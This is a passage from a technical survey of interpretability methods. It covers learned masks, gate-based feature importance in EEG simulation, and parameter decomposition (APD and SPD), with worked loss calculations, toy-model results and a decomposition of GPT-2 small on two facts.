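They also compared DiffMask with and without the shared predictor on a question-answering model. One question asked where the Broncos, an American football team, practised for the Super Bowl. When they optimised a mask for this example alone, the result resembled that of erasure, which kept little more than the answer and dropped even the question. The shared predictor kept the question, the word "practice" and the names that could have been the answer. This is only one example, but it directly shows the benefit of sharing because the method is otherwise the same.

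Sharing one mask predictor across inputs does not help in every design. L2X uses one selector for all inputs, but its predictor learns to infer the answer from which features the selector picks. DiffMask avoids this because the target model is frozen and only the filler vector can adapt. De Cao and colleagues criticise an earlier method whose mask predictor also reads later layers, since this reintroduces hindsight. By the same reasoning, DiffMask's own masks are less informative near the top of the target model, where the hidden states already contain the answer. A large enough mask predictor might also work out the answer from the early states.

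### Learned gates compared with retraining

Some researchers train gates on input features together with the rest of a network and interpret the gate values as importance. Deshmukh, Brenner and colleagues (2026), in *Gate-Based Feature Importance in Simulation-Based Inference for EEG*, tested this interpretation. They used a standard model of brain activity to simulate EEG, the electrical signals recorded at the scalp. They then trained a network to recover four settings of the simulation from seven statistics of the signal at five electrodes.

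In the gated versions, a small network takes the seven statistics as input and gives each a weight between 0 and 1. The main network receives each statistic multiplied by its weight, and both networks train on the same objective. One version sets the weights independently with a sigmoid, and the other uses a softmax to make them sum to 1. The importance score is the weight times the size of the standardised statistic, averaged over many simulations.

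As a benchmark, Deshmukh and colleagues left out one statistic at a time and retrained from scratch. They measured the drop in R², the share of the variation in the true settings that the network's estimates explain. They repeated everything with nine random seeds. (In the table, Hjorth mobility and complexity describe how fast and how irregularly the signal fluctuates.)

| Statistic | Drop in R² when left out | Rank by retraining | Rank by sigmoid gate | Rank by softmax gate |
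|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total signal power | 0.210 | 1 | 7 | 6 |
| Kurtosis | 0.042 | 2 | 6 | 7 |
| Skewness | 0.041 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Hjorth complexity | 0.041 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Hjorth mobility | 0.031 | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| Dominant frequency | 0.012 | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| Spectral slope | 0.002 | 7 | 5 | 3 |

The gates ranked the most important statistic last or second to last. The average rank correlation with retraining was −0.61 for the sigmoid gate and −0.56 for the softmax gate. Using the gate weights without the size of the statistic weakened the correlations to −0.30 and −0.21. R² was 0.791 without gates and 0.792 with the sigmoid gate, so poor performance does not explain the mismatch. Deshmukh and colleagues conclude that researchers should check learned weights against a causal measure, such as retraining, before reporting them as importance.

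They do not establish what the gates were tracking. One likely problem is that the objective doesn't tie a sigmoid gate's value to importance. If a gate multiplies a statistic by 0.25 and the next layer multiplies it by 4, the result is the same as with no gate.

Retraining also tests whether the other statistics can make up for a missing one, which is not what a gate is supposed to measure. Dominant frequency and Hjorth mobility both reflect how fast the signal oscillates, so a network could rely heavily on either and still do well after retraining without it. The high gate scores of these two statistics may therefore be partly right. This argument is a much less plausible defense of the low scores for total signal power, which no other statistic could replace.

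### Whether masks survive partial ablation

If a part of a network does not matter, deleting half of it should be as harmless as deleting all of it, and so should restoring it while other parts stay deleted. Methods that use the learned mask as the ablation never train for this. Bushnaq and colleagues (2026) argue that such masks are very unlikely to withstand partial ablations chosen to do damage, and that the subnetworks are therefore unlikely to match how the model computes. Their own method uses the scores only to set the range from which it draws masks.

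A mask can fail when two parts cancel out. Suppose one part adds 5 to the output and another subtracts 5. Deleting both lowers the penalty without changing the output, so training favours it. But both parts were active, since deleting only half of the first part changes the output by 2.5.

Supermasks fail most extremely, because restoring all the deleted weights brings back a random network that can only guess. A trained network automatically passes when all the weights are restored, because that brings back the original model, but it may still fail when only some of them are restored.

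The objection by Bushnaq and colleagues is a judgement about related work, and they did not test it with an experiment. Csordás and colleagues, who had the supermask results in mind, ran the closest test. They applied their finished masks to only about half of a network, either the layers near the input or those near the output, and left the rest unmasked. Accuracy fell only slightly in nearly all of their networks. The exception was a very large network for adding numbers, which did much worse with its early layers masked, though still far better than chance. A smaller version behaved like the other networks.

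This suggests that masks on trained networks mostly select existing computations. Csordás and colleagues plausibly argue that because their masks train on part of the task the network has already learned, the easiest solution is to keep the weights that already do it. But they tried only two ablations per network, each restoring whole layers, and each mask covered a whole task. Neither ablation was random or chosen to cause damage, so the objection remains largely untested, especially for masks that change with every input.

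## Parameter decomposition with a learned importance network

The masks described so far select from parts that researchers fixed in advance, such as single weights or attention heads. Parameter decomposition also has to find the parts. It writes each weight matrix as a sum of simpler matrices, only a few of which are needed for any one input.

In recent versions, the simpler matrices are *subcomponents*, each made from two vectors:

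$$W \;\approx\; \sum_{c=1}^{C} u_c\, v_c^{\top}$$

Such a matrix has rank one. For an input activity a, subcomponent c adds u_c to the output, scaled by the dot product of a and v_c. There can be more subcomponents than W has rows or columns.

The Toy Model of Superposition shows why extra subcomponents help. This tiny network compresses five input features into two hidden numbers and is trained to restore them. Its first matrix has five columns, one per feature, but only rank two, so two subcomponents are enough to rebuild it. Five subcomponents, one per column, are still better because an average input needs fewer of them. Each feature is present 5% of the time, so an average input needs 0.25 of the five. With only two, each would have to serve at least four features, because no two columns lie along the same line, and an average input would need at least 0.37.

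### Selection by gradient in APD

The first method of this kind, Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD), had no importance network. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, made each part a complete set of weights, as large as the target model itself. For each input, they estimated the importance of part P_c from gradients:

$$A_c(x) \;=\; \sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{o=1}^{d}\big(\nabla_\theta f_o(x)\cdot P_c\big)^2}$$

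Here f_o is one of the target model's d outputs and θ is its weights. The formula estimates how much removing the part would change the outputs, assuming the outputs vary linearly with the weights. APD then added up the k parts with the highest estimates and trained their sum to reproduce the target model's output. A second loss trained all the parts to sum to the original weights, and a third pushed the active parts towards low rank.

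A fixed formula produces these scores, so no second network can learn to pass information through them. The parts can still be invented, as in the earlier example of a lookup table with one part per training input. To rule this out, Braun and colleagues wanted any combination of inactive parts to be removable, fully or partly. Testing every combination is intractable, so APD used the gradient estimates instead.

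Those estimates can be badly wrong. Suppose the output is max(0, s), and one part adds 3 to s while another subtracts 5. The output and its gradient are then both 0, so both parts get an importance of 0. But removing the second part raises the output to 3. Braun and colleagues expected similar errors in language models, where attention can saturate and leave almost no gradient.

Choosing k, the number of parts APD kept active for each batch of inputs, caused more trouble because nobody knows in advance how many mechanisms an input uses. Some batches contained fewer than k features, and the computation for one feature then spread over several parts. Other parts handled two features, and some stopped responding to any input, so Braun and colleagues trained 130 parts to find 100 mechanisms. Finding the right solution often took extensive tuning.

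Memory was also a problem. The toy model with those 100 mechanisms has two weight matrices of 50,000 entries each, so storing 130 full-sized parts takes 13 million numbers. A rank-one matrix of the same shape can be stored with 1,050 numbers, so 100 of them for each weight matrix take 210,000.

### One training step in SPD

In June 2025, Bushnaq and colleagues replaced the gradient formula and the fixed k with a network that learns to score the parts. In their method, Stochastic Parameter Decomposition (SPD), each subcomponent has a very small network of its own, and together these make up the importance network. A training step runs as follows:

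1. The target model processes a batch of inputs. SPD records the output and the activity a that enters each weight matrix.
2. For each subcomponent, the importance network takes the number h = v · a and returns a score g between 0 and 1. A score of 0 predicts that removing the subcomponent, wholly or partly, will leave the output unchanged. A score of 1 predicts that any removal will change it.
3. SPD draws a random number r between 0 and 1 for each subcomponent and sets its mask entry to m = g + (1 − g)r.
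4. It rebuilds every weight matrix as W′, the sum of the subcomponents multiplied by their mask entries, and runs the model again.
5. It then runs the model once more for each matrix, masking only that matrix and leaving the others whole.
6. It adds up four losses, and a single optimiser updates the subcomponents and the importance network together.

If g = 0.3 and r = 0.5, then m = 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65, so the subcomponent runs at 65% of its strength. Another random draw might give r = 0.1 and m = 0.37, but the mask m can never fall below the score g. A score of 0.3 is therefore a prediction that the model can lose up to 70% of this subcomponent without harm.

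With one random draw per step, which Bushnaq and colleagues found sufficient, the four losses are:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{faith}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\Big\lVert W^l - \sum_c u^l_c (v^l_c)^{\top}\Big\rVert^2$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{all}} = D\big(f(x\mid W'^1,\dots,W'^L),\; f(x\mid W^1,\dots,W^L)\big)$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{single}} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L} D\big(f(x\mid W^1,\dots,W'^l,\dots,W^L),\; f(x\mid W^1,\dots,W^L)\big)$$

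$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{imp}} = \sum_{l=1}^{L}\sum_{c=1}^{C} \lvert g^l_c(x)\rvert^p$$

N is the number of weights, L the number of matrices and D a measure of the distance between two outputs. SPD minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{faith}} + \beta_1\mathcal{L}_{\text{all}} + \beta_2\mathcal{L}_{\text{single}} + \beta_3\mathcal{L}_{\text{imp}}$$

The first loss enforces parameter faithfulness, which means the subcomponents sum to the original weights. The next two are reconstruction losses, and the last is the penalty on high scores. In the toy models, β₁ and β₂ were 1, while β₃ ranged from 0.000005 to 0.003.

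Bushnaq and colleagues added the matrix-by-matrix loss in 2025 because masking everything at once gives a noisy training signal. In their 2026 paper, they report that the two reconstruction losses worked better together than either did alone, and they attribute this to the greater variety of ablations. The matrix-by-matrix loss requires an extra run for every matrix, which means many extra runs in a large model.

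### How one error trains both the parts and their scores

Joint training enters through the reconstruction losses. Take the simple case in which SPD masks only one matrix, so that its input a is the same as in the target model. Let δ be the gradient of the reconstruction loss with respect to the output of that matrix. For a single subcomponent,

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial u} = m\,h\,\delta, \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial g} = (1-r)\,h\,(u\cdot\delta)$$

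The same error signal δ appears in both. In the example with m = 0.65 and r = 0.5, suppose h = 2 and u · δ = −0.1, so adding a little more of u to the output would reduce the loss. The gradient for the score is 0.5 × 2 × (−0.1) = −0.1, so gradient descent raises the score. The same step changes u in proportion to 1.3δ.

Training can therefore correct an output error by changing either what the subcomponent writes or how much of it stays on for that input. The reconstruction loss does not distinguish between these changes, but the faithfulness loss, which ties the subcomponents to the original weights, constrains only the first. The importance network is routing if its control over how much stays on performs computation that the target model's weights should perform.

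The vector v is part of the subcomponent, and it also determines h, the importance network's only input. Training can therefore turn v towards a direction that makes the score easier to predict, even if the target model reads a slightly different direction. The faithfulness loss limits this, but it constrains only the sum of the subcomponents, so opposite changes in two subcomponents can cancel out without affecting the loss.

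Training everything at once has a practical benefit. In APD, only the selected parts received a gradient from the reconstruction loss, so a part that was wrongly left out had no direct way to recover. In SPD, a subcomponent with a score of 0 still has a mask of r, which is almost never exactly 0, so it keeps affecting the output and learning. Bushnaq and colleagues think this is one reason SPD trains more reliably.

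### The all-ones solution and the penalty

Without the penalty, the importance network could give every subcomponent a score of 1 on every input. Every mask entry would then be 1 whatever the value of r, and both reconstruction losses would be zero. Any set of rank-one matrices that sum to the original weight matrix would achieve this, so the subcomponents could otherwise be arbitrary.

The penalty discourages this solution. For a model with 20 subcomponents in each of two matrices, it would be 40β₃ on every input. Lower scores reduce the penalty but expose the subcomponents to random removal, which raises the reconstruction losses if the model needed them. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that any positive β₃ would be enough to make the right decomposition the best one in an ideal case, where training has no noise and unused mechanisms have no effect on the output.

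The exponent p matters less in SPD than it would in a sparse autoencoder, where p = 2 would reward splitting a feature. One feature with an activation of 1 adds 1 to the penalty, while two copies at 0.5 add 0.25 each, or 0.5 in total. But if an SPD subcomponent splits into two halves, the model's output depends on both, so both scores stay near 1 and the penalty doubles. This is consistent with the toy experiments, which worked with p = 1 for some models and p = 2 for others.

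Real training is not ideal, and the size of the penalty does affect the scores. Consider one subcomponent that the output needs, with a contribution of size A. Under a mask m, the output falls short by (1 − m)A. Averaged over r, the squared error is A²(1 − g)²/3. Adding a penalty of βg² and minimising the total gives

$$g \;=\; \frac{A^2}{A^2 + 3\beta}$$

The score settles at 0.97 when β is 1% of A², and at 0.5 when β is a third of A², even though the model needs the whole subcomponent. The weights need not shrink, because the penalty applies only to the scores. Bushnaq and colleagues regard slightly low scores as mostly harmless, since a score of 0.95 allows at most 5% of the subcomponent to be removed.

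### Too small and too large a penalty

Bushnaq and colleagues varied β₃ on the Toy Model of Compressed Computation, the model with 100 mechanisms that APD had needed 130 parts for. It must output x + max(x, 0) for each of 100 input features, with only 50 neurons. The matrix W_in feeds the neurons, and W_out carries their results back. After each training run, the researchers switched on one feature at a time, at a value of 0.75, and looked at the scores.

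| Penalty | Scores in W_in | Scores in W_out |
|---|---|---|
| Too small | many subcomponents active for one feature | no clean structure to interpret |
| About right | one subcomponent per feature | 50 subcomponents, active together |
| Too large | one main subcomponent per feature, scores far below 1 | about one subcomponent per feature, with small scores for others |

The scores in W_out look noisy even at a good setting. Its 50 subcomponents are always active together, so only their sum matters, and training can divide that sum in any number of ways. Too small a penalty shows most clearly in W_in, where a single feature activates many subcomponents. One likely reason is that unused mechanisms still add a little interference to the output, and a weak penalty lets the importance network keep subcomponents active only to reproduce that interference.

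When the penalty was too large, the scores fell well below 1 and the reconstruction losses rose, as expected from the formula above. For models whose mechanisms are unknown, Bushnaq and colleagues suggest checking that at least some scores reach 1 on most inputs. If none do, β₃ is probably too high.

Bushnaq and colleagues describe β₃ as much more forgiving than APD's k, but in their 2026 guide to training VPD, SPD's successor, they list the penalty among the most sensitive settings. Too high a value collapses the decomposition and ruins reconstruction, and too low a value leaves too many subcomponents active at once.

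### Masks that went below zero

The large penalty also split W_out into about 100 subcomponents, roughly one per feature, instead of 50 that work together. This split turned out to be mostly an error in the method. It looked like sparsity pressure had produced parts that the target model does not have.

The cause was how SPD kept scores between 0 and 1. Cutting scores off at 0 blocks the gradient, so a subcomponent that reaches 0 may never switch back on. To avoid this, the 2025 version let scores fall slightly below 0, at a hundredth of the normal rate. A raw score of −50 became −0.5, and the mask could then be anything from −0.5 to 1. Bushnaq and colleagues reasoned that if a subcomponent has no effect on the output, reversing its sign should have none either.

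The penalty used a different version of the score, which treated everything below 0 as 0, so negative scores cost nothing. They could also be useful. Suppose a subcomponent only disturbs the output, by an amount proportional to its mask. For a mask drawn evenly between g and 1, the average squared disturbance is proportional to

$$\frac{1 + g + g^2}{3}$$

This is 0.33 at g = 0 but only 0.25 at g = −0.5. Negative scores have a larger advantage when several subcomponents disturb the output in the same direction, because positive and negative masks partly cancel. The importance network could thus make spurious subcomponents less harmful without penalty, by using masks that do not correspond to removing anything. This plausibly explains how negative masks helped the split solution survive.

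In 2026, Bushnaq and colleagues reported that negative masks had made training unstable and that the splitting "largely disappears" without them. Their corrected version sets scores below 0 to 0 when the model runs. The gradient calculation still lets a weak signal through for those scores, but only if it would raise them.

The original plots could not have shown the problem. Goodfire's *SPD paper report*, which collects the training runs, explains that the plots show the scores as used in the penalty, so every negative score appears as 0.

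### Results on toy models with known mechanisms

On the Toy Model of Superposition, a researcher can compare the subcomponents directly with the columns of the weight matrix. The table gives two averages for each method. Direction is the cosine similarity between each column and the subcomponent that matches it best, where 1 means they point the same way. Length is the size of that subcomponent divided by the size of the column.

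| Model | APD direction | APD length | SPD direction | SPD length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 features, 2 hidden numbers | 0.998 | 0.893 | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| 40 features, 10 hidden numbers | 0.996 | 0.935 | 1.000 | 1.010 |
| 5 features, with identity matrix | failed | failed | 1.000 | 0.992 |
| 40 features, with identity matrix | failed | failed | 1.000 | 1.031 |

APD found the right directions in the first two models, but its parts were 7–11% too short. Braun and colleagues suspected that this shrinkage came from a conflict between reconstructing the output and keeping the parts simple. SPD's subcomponents have rank one by construction, so it has no simplicity loss, and the shrinkage almost disappeared. These results held across random seeds.

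This is stronger evidence than a low reconstruction loss, because invented parts would be unlikely to match the columns of the original matrix so closely.

The models in the last two rows have an extra identity matrix in the middle, which passes the hidden activations on unchanged. This tests whether SPD will split a simple operation into many narrow ones. A transcoder could keep lowering its sparsity loss here by adding more and more specialised features. In the smaller model, SPD had 20 subcomponents available per matrix but used only two for the identity matrix and five for the first matrix. The rest shrank to almost nothing.

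The compressed-computation results are harder to judge. SPD found 100 subcomponents in W_in, one per feature, and their connections to the neurons closely matched those of the target model. But the run allowed exactly 100 subcomponents per matrix, so the count alone proves little. The versions with more layers are better evidence, since SPD could use 400 or 500 subcomponents there and still found one group per feature.

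APD divided W_out into about 100 parts, one per feature, while SPD represented it as one operation made of 50 subcomponents. Bushnaq and colleagues believe SPD is right and attribute APD's result to a poor choice of k. But they did not know beforehand which result to expect, so W_out cannot serve as a test against a known mechanism. Their best supporting evidence is that SPD's parts match the neuron connections more closely and do not mix features as some of APD's did.

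Two further models spread the same kind of computation over several layers. One has 50 neurons in two layers and 100 features, and the other has 51 neurons in three layers and 102 features. SPD recovered the computation for each feature in both models, including the pieces in different layers, whereas APD had worked poorly with more than two layers. But in the two-layer model, SPD's subcomponents made the neurons' contributions systematically too large. This did not happen in the one-layer and three-layer models. Bushnaq and colleagues could not explain the problem, though they suspected poor settings.

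The results for these deeper models also depended on the random seed, possibly because of unlucky starting values. With a toy model, researchers can recognise a bad run by comparing it with the known mechanisms. In a language model, two seeds may give different decompositions with similar losses, and researchers could not tell from the losses alone which to trust. The toy models' known mechanisms also made it easy to see which subcomponents belonged together, since SPD does not group them.

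Bushnaq and colleagues suggest testing SPD on a known mechanism planted in such a model, for example by inserting an identity matrix between two layers and checking whether SPD recovers it as a single operation. This would help set the penalty, but it is an easy case because an identity matrix does the same thing on every input, so the importance network has almost nothing to predict.

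## How an importance network can compute, and how random masks hinder it

An identity matrix is easy to decompose correctly, and it is the simplest example of how an importance network could perform a matrix's computation in its place. A 2 × 2 identity matrix returns any pair of numbers unchanged. The correct decomposition has two subcomponents, one for each axis, and almost every input needs both. A decomposition that switched on one specialised subcomponent per input would incur only half the penalty.

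### A ring of directions

Such a decomposition can use many subcomponents arranged in a ring. Each reads from and writes to a single direction, and the importance network switches on the one whose direction is closest to the input. The papers do not include a numerical calculation for this example, so the one below is original.

Take eight unit vectors d₀ to d₇, spaced 22.5° apart. They cover half a circle, which is enough because d and −d give the same matrix. Subcomponent k is the outer product of d_k with itself. If θ_k is the angle of d_k, the eight sum to

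$$\sum_{k=0}^{7} d_k d_k^{\top} \;=\; \begin{pmatrix}\sum\cos^2\theta_k & \sum\cos\theta_k\sin\theta_k\\ \sum\cos\theta_k\sin\theta_k & \sum\sin^2\theta_k\end{pmatrix} \;=\; 4I$$

This is four times the identity matrix, so the decomposition also needs a filler of −3I to correct the sum. The filler has rank two and takes two more subcomponents, which score 0 on every input.

When the input x is d₀, the importance network gives the first subcomponent a score of 1 and all the others a score of 0. The active subcomponent outputs d₀(d₀ · x) = x, which is the correct output. The faithfulness loss is also zero, because the ring and the filler add up to I. If the scores are used as the masks, the ring therefore matches the correct decomposition on every loss except the penalty, which is lower for the ring because it has one active subcomponent instead of two.

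An input of length 1 that falls between two directions is at most 11.25° from the nearer one, so its squared error is at most about 0.04. Adding enough directions to the ring makes this error as small as desired.

The active subcomponent can produce output only along its own direction. Fixing the choice of d₀ and rotating the input by 90° gives an output of zero, whereas the identity matrix would return the rotated input. The output points the right way only because the importance network computes the input's direction and selects a matching subcomponent.

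### The same ring under random masks

SPD masks each subcomponent by a random number between its score g and 1. The active subcomponent has a score of 1, so its mask is always 1. The other seven and the filler have scores of 0, so their masks can fall anywhere between 0 and 1, with a mean of 1/2 and a variance of 1/12. If one of the filler's two axes lies along d₀, only that half of the filler responds to x, and the output is

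$$x \;+\; \sum_{k=1}^{7} r_k\cos\theta_k\, d_k \;-\; 3\,r_8\,x$$

The expected error follows in three steps:

1. At full strength, the seven inactive directions would add 4x − x = 3x. At their average strength of one half, they add 1.5x. The filler removes 1.5x on average, so the mean output is x, which is correct.
2. The masks are independent, so their variances add up. A subcomponent that would contribute a vector of length a at full strength adds a²/12 to the expected squared error. For the seven directions, a² is 0.854, 0.5, 0.146, 0, 0.146, 0.5 and 0.854, which makes 3 in total. For the filler, it is 9.
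3. The expected squared error is (3 + 9)/12 = 1.0.

Under random masks, the ring has the same squared error as an output of zero, so it does no better than deleting the matrix. The correct decomposition has no error, because both of its scores are 1 and random masking cannot change it.

The same steps work for any number n of evenly spaced directions. They sum to (n/2)I, and the expected squared error for an input along one of them is n(n − 2)/48.

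| Decomposition | Active per input | Squared error, scores as masks | Expected squared error, random masks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two axes (correct) | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Ring of 5, with filler | 1 | 0 | 0.31 |
| Ring of 8, with filler | 1 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Ring of 16, with filler | 1 | 0 | 4.7 |

A finer ring handles in-between inputs better than a coarser one when the scores are the masks, but random masks hinder it more because it needs a larger filler.

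The ring can still be worthwhile under random masks, but only if the penalty it saves is larger than the error it causes. With eight directions, the penalty on one active subcomponent would have to exceed 1.0. In 2025, Bushnaq and colleagues used a penalty of 0.003 for their small toy model with an identity matrix. That model has five features, so a ring of five would be enough, and the ring's error of 0.31 is about a hundred times the penalty. The comparison is rough because inputs in the toy model vary in length and SPD measures the error at the model's output instead of at the matrix.

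The error from random masks also falls if the filler consists of many small pieces, whose random errors partly cancel. Cutting it into 100 equal pieces along each axis reduces its contribution to the error from 0.75 to 0.0075. The seven inactive directions still contribute 0.25, so the ring remains a poor choice at ordinary penalties. But a decomposition with thousands of spare subcomponents can split the filler into more pieces than a toy model with 20. Errors from masks chosen to do the most damage would not cancel in this way.

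### Why the masks have to vary independently

The ring's output is correct when only the active subcomponent is on, and also when every subcomponent is on, because x + 3x − 3x = x. It stays correct under partial ablation if all the inactive subcomponents share one mask r, since x + 3rx − 3rx = x. The error appears only when the inactive subcomponents receive different masks, so a researcher who tested only the sparse version, the full version and every uniform blend of the two would miss it.

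The developers had this stricter requirement in mind before they built SPD. They were already planning to replace APD's gradient estimates with learned masks when Apollo Research, their employer at the time, announced APD. A commenter asked whether such masks would find mechanisms that the model does not have, as can happen in circuit searches. The developers replied that a part counts as inactive only if the output stays the same along every path that gradually switches off the inactive parts, in any combination. If the output is the same for all those masks, choosing among them cannot do useful computation.

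Checking every combination is impossible, so SPD samples random masks. Bushnaq and colleagues argued in 2025 that the average error over many random masks approximates the full requirement. This is true if the average error is exactly zero, because outputs vary continuously with the masks, so an error on any combination would raise the average above zero. In practice the average is never exactly zero, and it can be small even when a few combinations have large errors.

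The same discussion compared parameter decomposition with mixture-of-experts models, in which a gate picks the blocks of the network that run on each input. The reply suggested that running all the experts at once would probably break such a model, whereas all of APD's parts can run together. Goodfire has since likened SPD to turning a model into a very fine-grained mixture of experts. The analogy holds for sparsity, but a decomposition, unlike a mixture of experts, must not depend on its gate for computation. The ring is a mixture of experts with a filler added so that it passes the test of running everything at once.

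This also exposes a gap in one argument for the method. Bushnaq and colleagues wrote in 2025 that extra subcomponents cannot improve the decomposition of a linear map, because the subcomponents would no longer sum to the original weights. But a filler can always restore the sum, so the argument also depends on the random masks, which penalize the filler.

SPD avoided the ring in the small toy model. In the larger one, where 40 features created a strong incentive to specialise, it found the correct ten subcomponents for the 10 × 10 identity matrix. These results are consistent with the argument, but they don't isolate the effect of random masks because the paper has no matching run that uses the scores as masks. The importance network may also have been too limited to use a ring. Each of its small networks receives only a single number, so it cannot distinguish a short input along its own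 direction from a longer input at an angle.

### One component per data point

The lookup-table decomposition that Bushnaq and colleagues described in 2026 uses the same trick on a whole model. Each training input x has its own component θ_x, chosen so that

$$f(x\mid\theta_x) \;=\; f(x\mid\theta)$$

where θ stands for the target model's weights, and a filler again makes the total correct.

A rank-one component is enough for each matrix. If the activity a enters a matrix W, the subcomponent

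$$\frac{(Wa)\,a^{\top}}{\lVert a\rVert^2}$$

outputs exactly Wa. When W is the identity and a has length 1, this is simply the outer product of a with itself, so the ring is a lookup table with eight entries.

The language model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed in 2026 has 24 matrices, not counting those that convert words to and from internal activity. Their decomposition has an average of 205 active subcomponents at each position in a text, while a lookup table would need only 24, one per matrix.

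Random masks give the table a large error because they switch on parts of other inputs' entries. Suppose the target model only doubles a number, and each of 100 training inputs has its own component that doubles. The components sum to 100 times the correct weight, so the filler has to be −99 times that weight. By the same calculation as for the ring, the expected squared error is (99 + 99²)/12 = 825 times the squared output. For N inputs the multiple is N(N − 1)/12, so the error grows roughly with the square of the number of inputs. The table doesn't reduce the number of active components here, since the correct decomposition also needs only one, but the example shows how quickly the filler grows.

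There is a practical reason to want components that leave each other's inputs alone. Researchers would like to explain a model on a few inputs at a time and then combine the explanations. If S₁ is the set of components active on x₁, and S₂ the set active on x₂, the components in both sets together should still give the right output on each input:

$$f\Big(x_1\,\Big|\sum_{i\in S_1\cup S_2}\theta_i\Big)\approx f(x_1\mid\theta), \qquad f\Big(x_2\,\Big|\sum_{i\in S_1\cup S_2}\theta_i\Big)\approx f(x_2\mid\theta)$$

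The ring fails here too. Each explanation is accurate on its own input, but when the subcomponents for d₀ and d₁ are both on, an input along d₀ produces an output 1.89 times as long as it should be.

Bushnaq and colleagues also measured how well their decomposed language model predicts text under different masks. The measure is cross-entropy, where lower is better.

| Version of the model | Cross-entropy |
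|---|---|
| Target model | 2.71 |
| All subcomponents fully on | 2.72 |
| Random masks | 2.84 |
| Scores used as masks | 2.99 |

A ring or a lookup table would reverse the last two rows, because its output is correct when the scores are used as the masks and wrong under random masks. The figures are therefore evidence against large-scale routing of this kind. This evidence is not decisive, because random masks leave half of each inactive subcomponent in place on average, and removing less usually does less harm. Training had also included random masks and masks chosen to do damage, but had not used the scores themselves as masks.

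### Decomposing GPT-2 small on two sentences

A complete lookup table fits easily for a very small dataset but is impractical for a large one. The 2026 decomposition, for example, had 38,912 subcomponents, fewer than the 65,536 text positions in a single evaluation batch.

Christensen and Smith ran into this problem with GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025). They wanted to study how it recalls two facts, so they decomposed it on only two sentences: "Kobe Bryant plays the sport of basketball" and "Tiger Woods plays the sport of golf". The model correctly predicts the last word of each.

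Two short sentences use very little of the model, so most of the weights are correctly inactive, and the decomposition can hide new computation among them. Subcomponents that the target model does not need on these sentences can change to produce the right answer directly, while other inactive subcomponents offset these changes so that the sum still matches the original weights. Christensen and Smith often saw the last layer keep more active subcomponents than it should, which allowed the earlier layers to be very sparse. A few invented subcomponents in the last layer could write "golf" directly to the output. With more data, these subcomponents would cause errors on other sentences.

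Even a correct decomposition of GPT-2 on two sentences would leave nearly everything inactive, so an inactive remainder is not suspicious in itself. The cheat is therefore harder to recognise here than in the ring, where a correct decomposition has no remainder.

Christensen and Smith address this by masking only a random selection of layers at each step and leaving the others as they are in the target model. An invented mechanism is then present only at steps when its own layer is masked, and even then it may conflict with the original weights in other layers.

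In a simplified case, the target model's first layer adds 5 to the score for "golf" and its second layer adds nothing. The decomposition gives the real mechanism an importance of 0. Its second layer contains an invented subcomponent that adds 5 and a filler that subtracts 5. These two cancel, so the total is still 5, as in the target model.

| Layers masked | Total, scores as masks | Squared error, scores as masks | Expected squared error, random masks |
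|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 5 | 0 | 4.2 |
| First only | 0 | 25 | 8.3 |
| Second only | 10 | 25 | 8.3 |

When only the first layer is masked, neither the real mechanism nor the invented one contributes, and when only the second is masked, both contribute and the total is too high. Partial masking doubles the expected error under random masks, and it reveals the invented mechanism even when the scores themselves are used as the masks.

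SPD's matrix-by-matrix loss already applies this idea to one matrix at a time, but a partial loss needs only one run and also covers groups of layers. Bushnaq and colleagues adopted a similar loss in 2026. For each position in a text, they pick a random number of matrices and mask only those. This takes no more compute than masking every matrix.

Christensen and Smith also trained on a loss that uses the scores directly as masks, both for the whole model and for random selections of layers. This loss seems to bring back the setting in which the ring succeeds. They added it because random masks give a noisy signal, and they found that exact masks tighten the lower limit on each mask and help training converge.

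The effect on the scores can be calculated for a single subcomponent that the output fully needs, with a contribution of size A, a score g and a penalty of (A²/3)g². Random masks alone give an average squared error of A²(1 − g)²/3, and the sum of this error and the penalty is lowest at g = 0.5. An equally weighted loss that uses the scores as masks adds A²(1 − g)², which moves the lowest point to g = 0.8. This added loss favors a higher score because a mask equal to the score always removes as much as the score allows, while a random mask usually removes less.

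The extra loss does not favor the ring over the correct decomposition, because both have zero error on it. The random masks still have to rule the ring out, which they can do only if their loss keeps enough weight. In the GPT-2 run, the two partial losses, one random and one exact, each had a weight of 10, while the three other reconstruction losses had 0.1 each and the penalty had 0.05. Random masks therefore kept about half of the total weight on reconstruction. They may have been needed more than in SPD's toy models, because the importance network in this run read the whole activity vector entering each matrix and could identify the vector's direction.

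### What the decompositions found

Across the two sentences, the decomposition of GPT-2 used 96 subcomponents, which Christensen and Smith call a 99% reduction in size. They add that attention complicates the count, because an attention head with no active subcomponents in its matching step still spreads its attention evenly.

In the feed-forward part of the first layer, two subcomponents were active only on the tokens "obe" and "Bryant", and one was active only on "Woods". To test them, the researchers went back to the original model. If û and v̂ are a subcomponent's write and read directions, scaled to length 1, they replaced the original matrix W with

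$$W \;-\; \big(\hat u^{\top} W \hat v\big)\,\hat u\,\hat v^{\top}$$

The term in brackets measures how strongly the original matrix turns the read direction into the write direction. For a subcomponent with no counterpart in W, it would usually be close to zero, and the edit would change little. But the edits sharply reduced the probability of the correct sport and left the other sentence mostly unaffected. For Kobe Bryant, the largest drop required edits for both the first name and the surname. The researchers also tested the edits on 100 other short facts and report little effect on unrelated examples.

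This is better evidence than a low reconstruction loss, because the edited model uses neither the importance network nor its masks. However, it covers only three of the 96 subcomponents, and it does not establish that they store the link between athlete and sport, since damaging how the model reads the name "Woods" could have the same effect. Christensen and Smith point out that the edited model still completes "The most famous athlete in golf is" with "Tiger Woods". But that prompt does not contain the name, so it would not activate a subcomponent that responds to "Woods".

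They give no figures for runs without the partial losses, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from them.

Their other experiment used a toy model with a known solution. The model had two layers with one attention head each and was trained on sequences of 64 tokens. In each sequence, a special token appears once at a random position and again at the end, and the model has to output the token that followed its first appearance. To do this, the first layer has to mark the token after the special one, and the second has to copy that token to the end.

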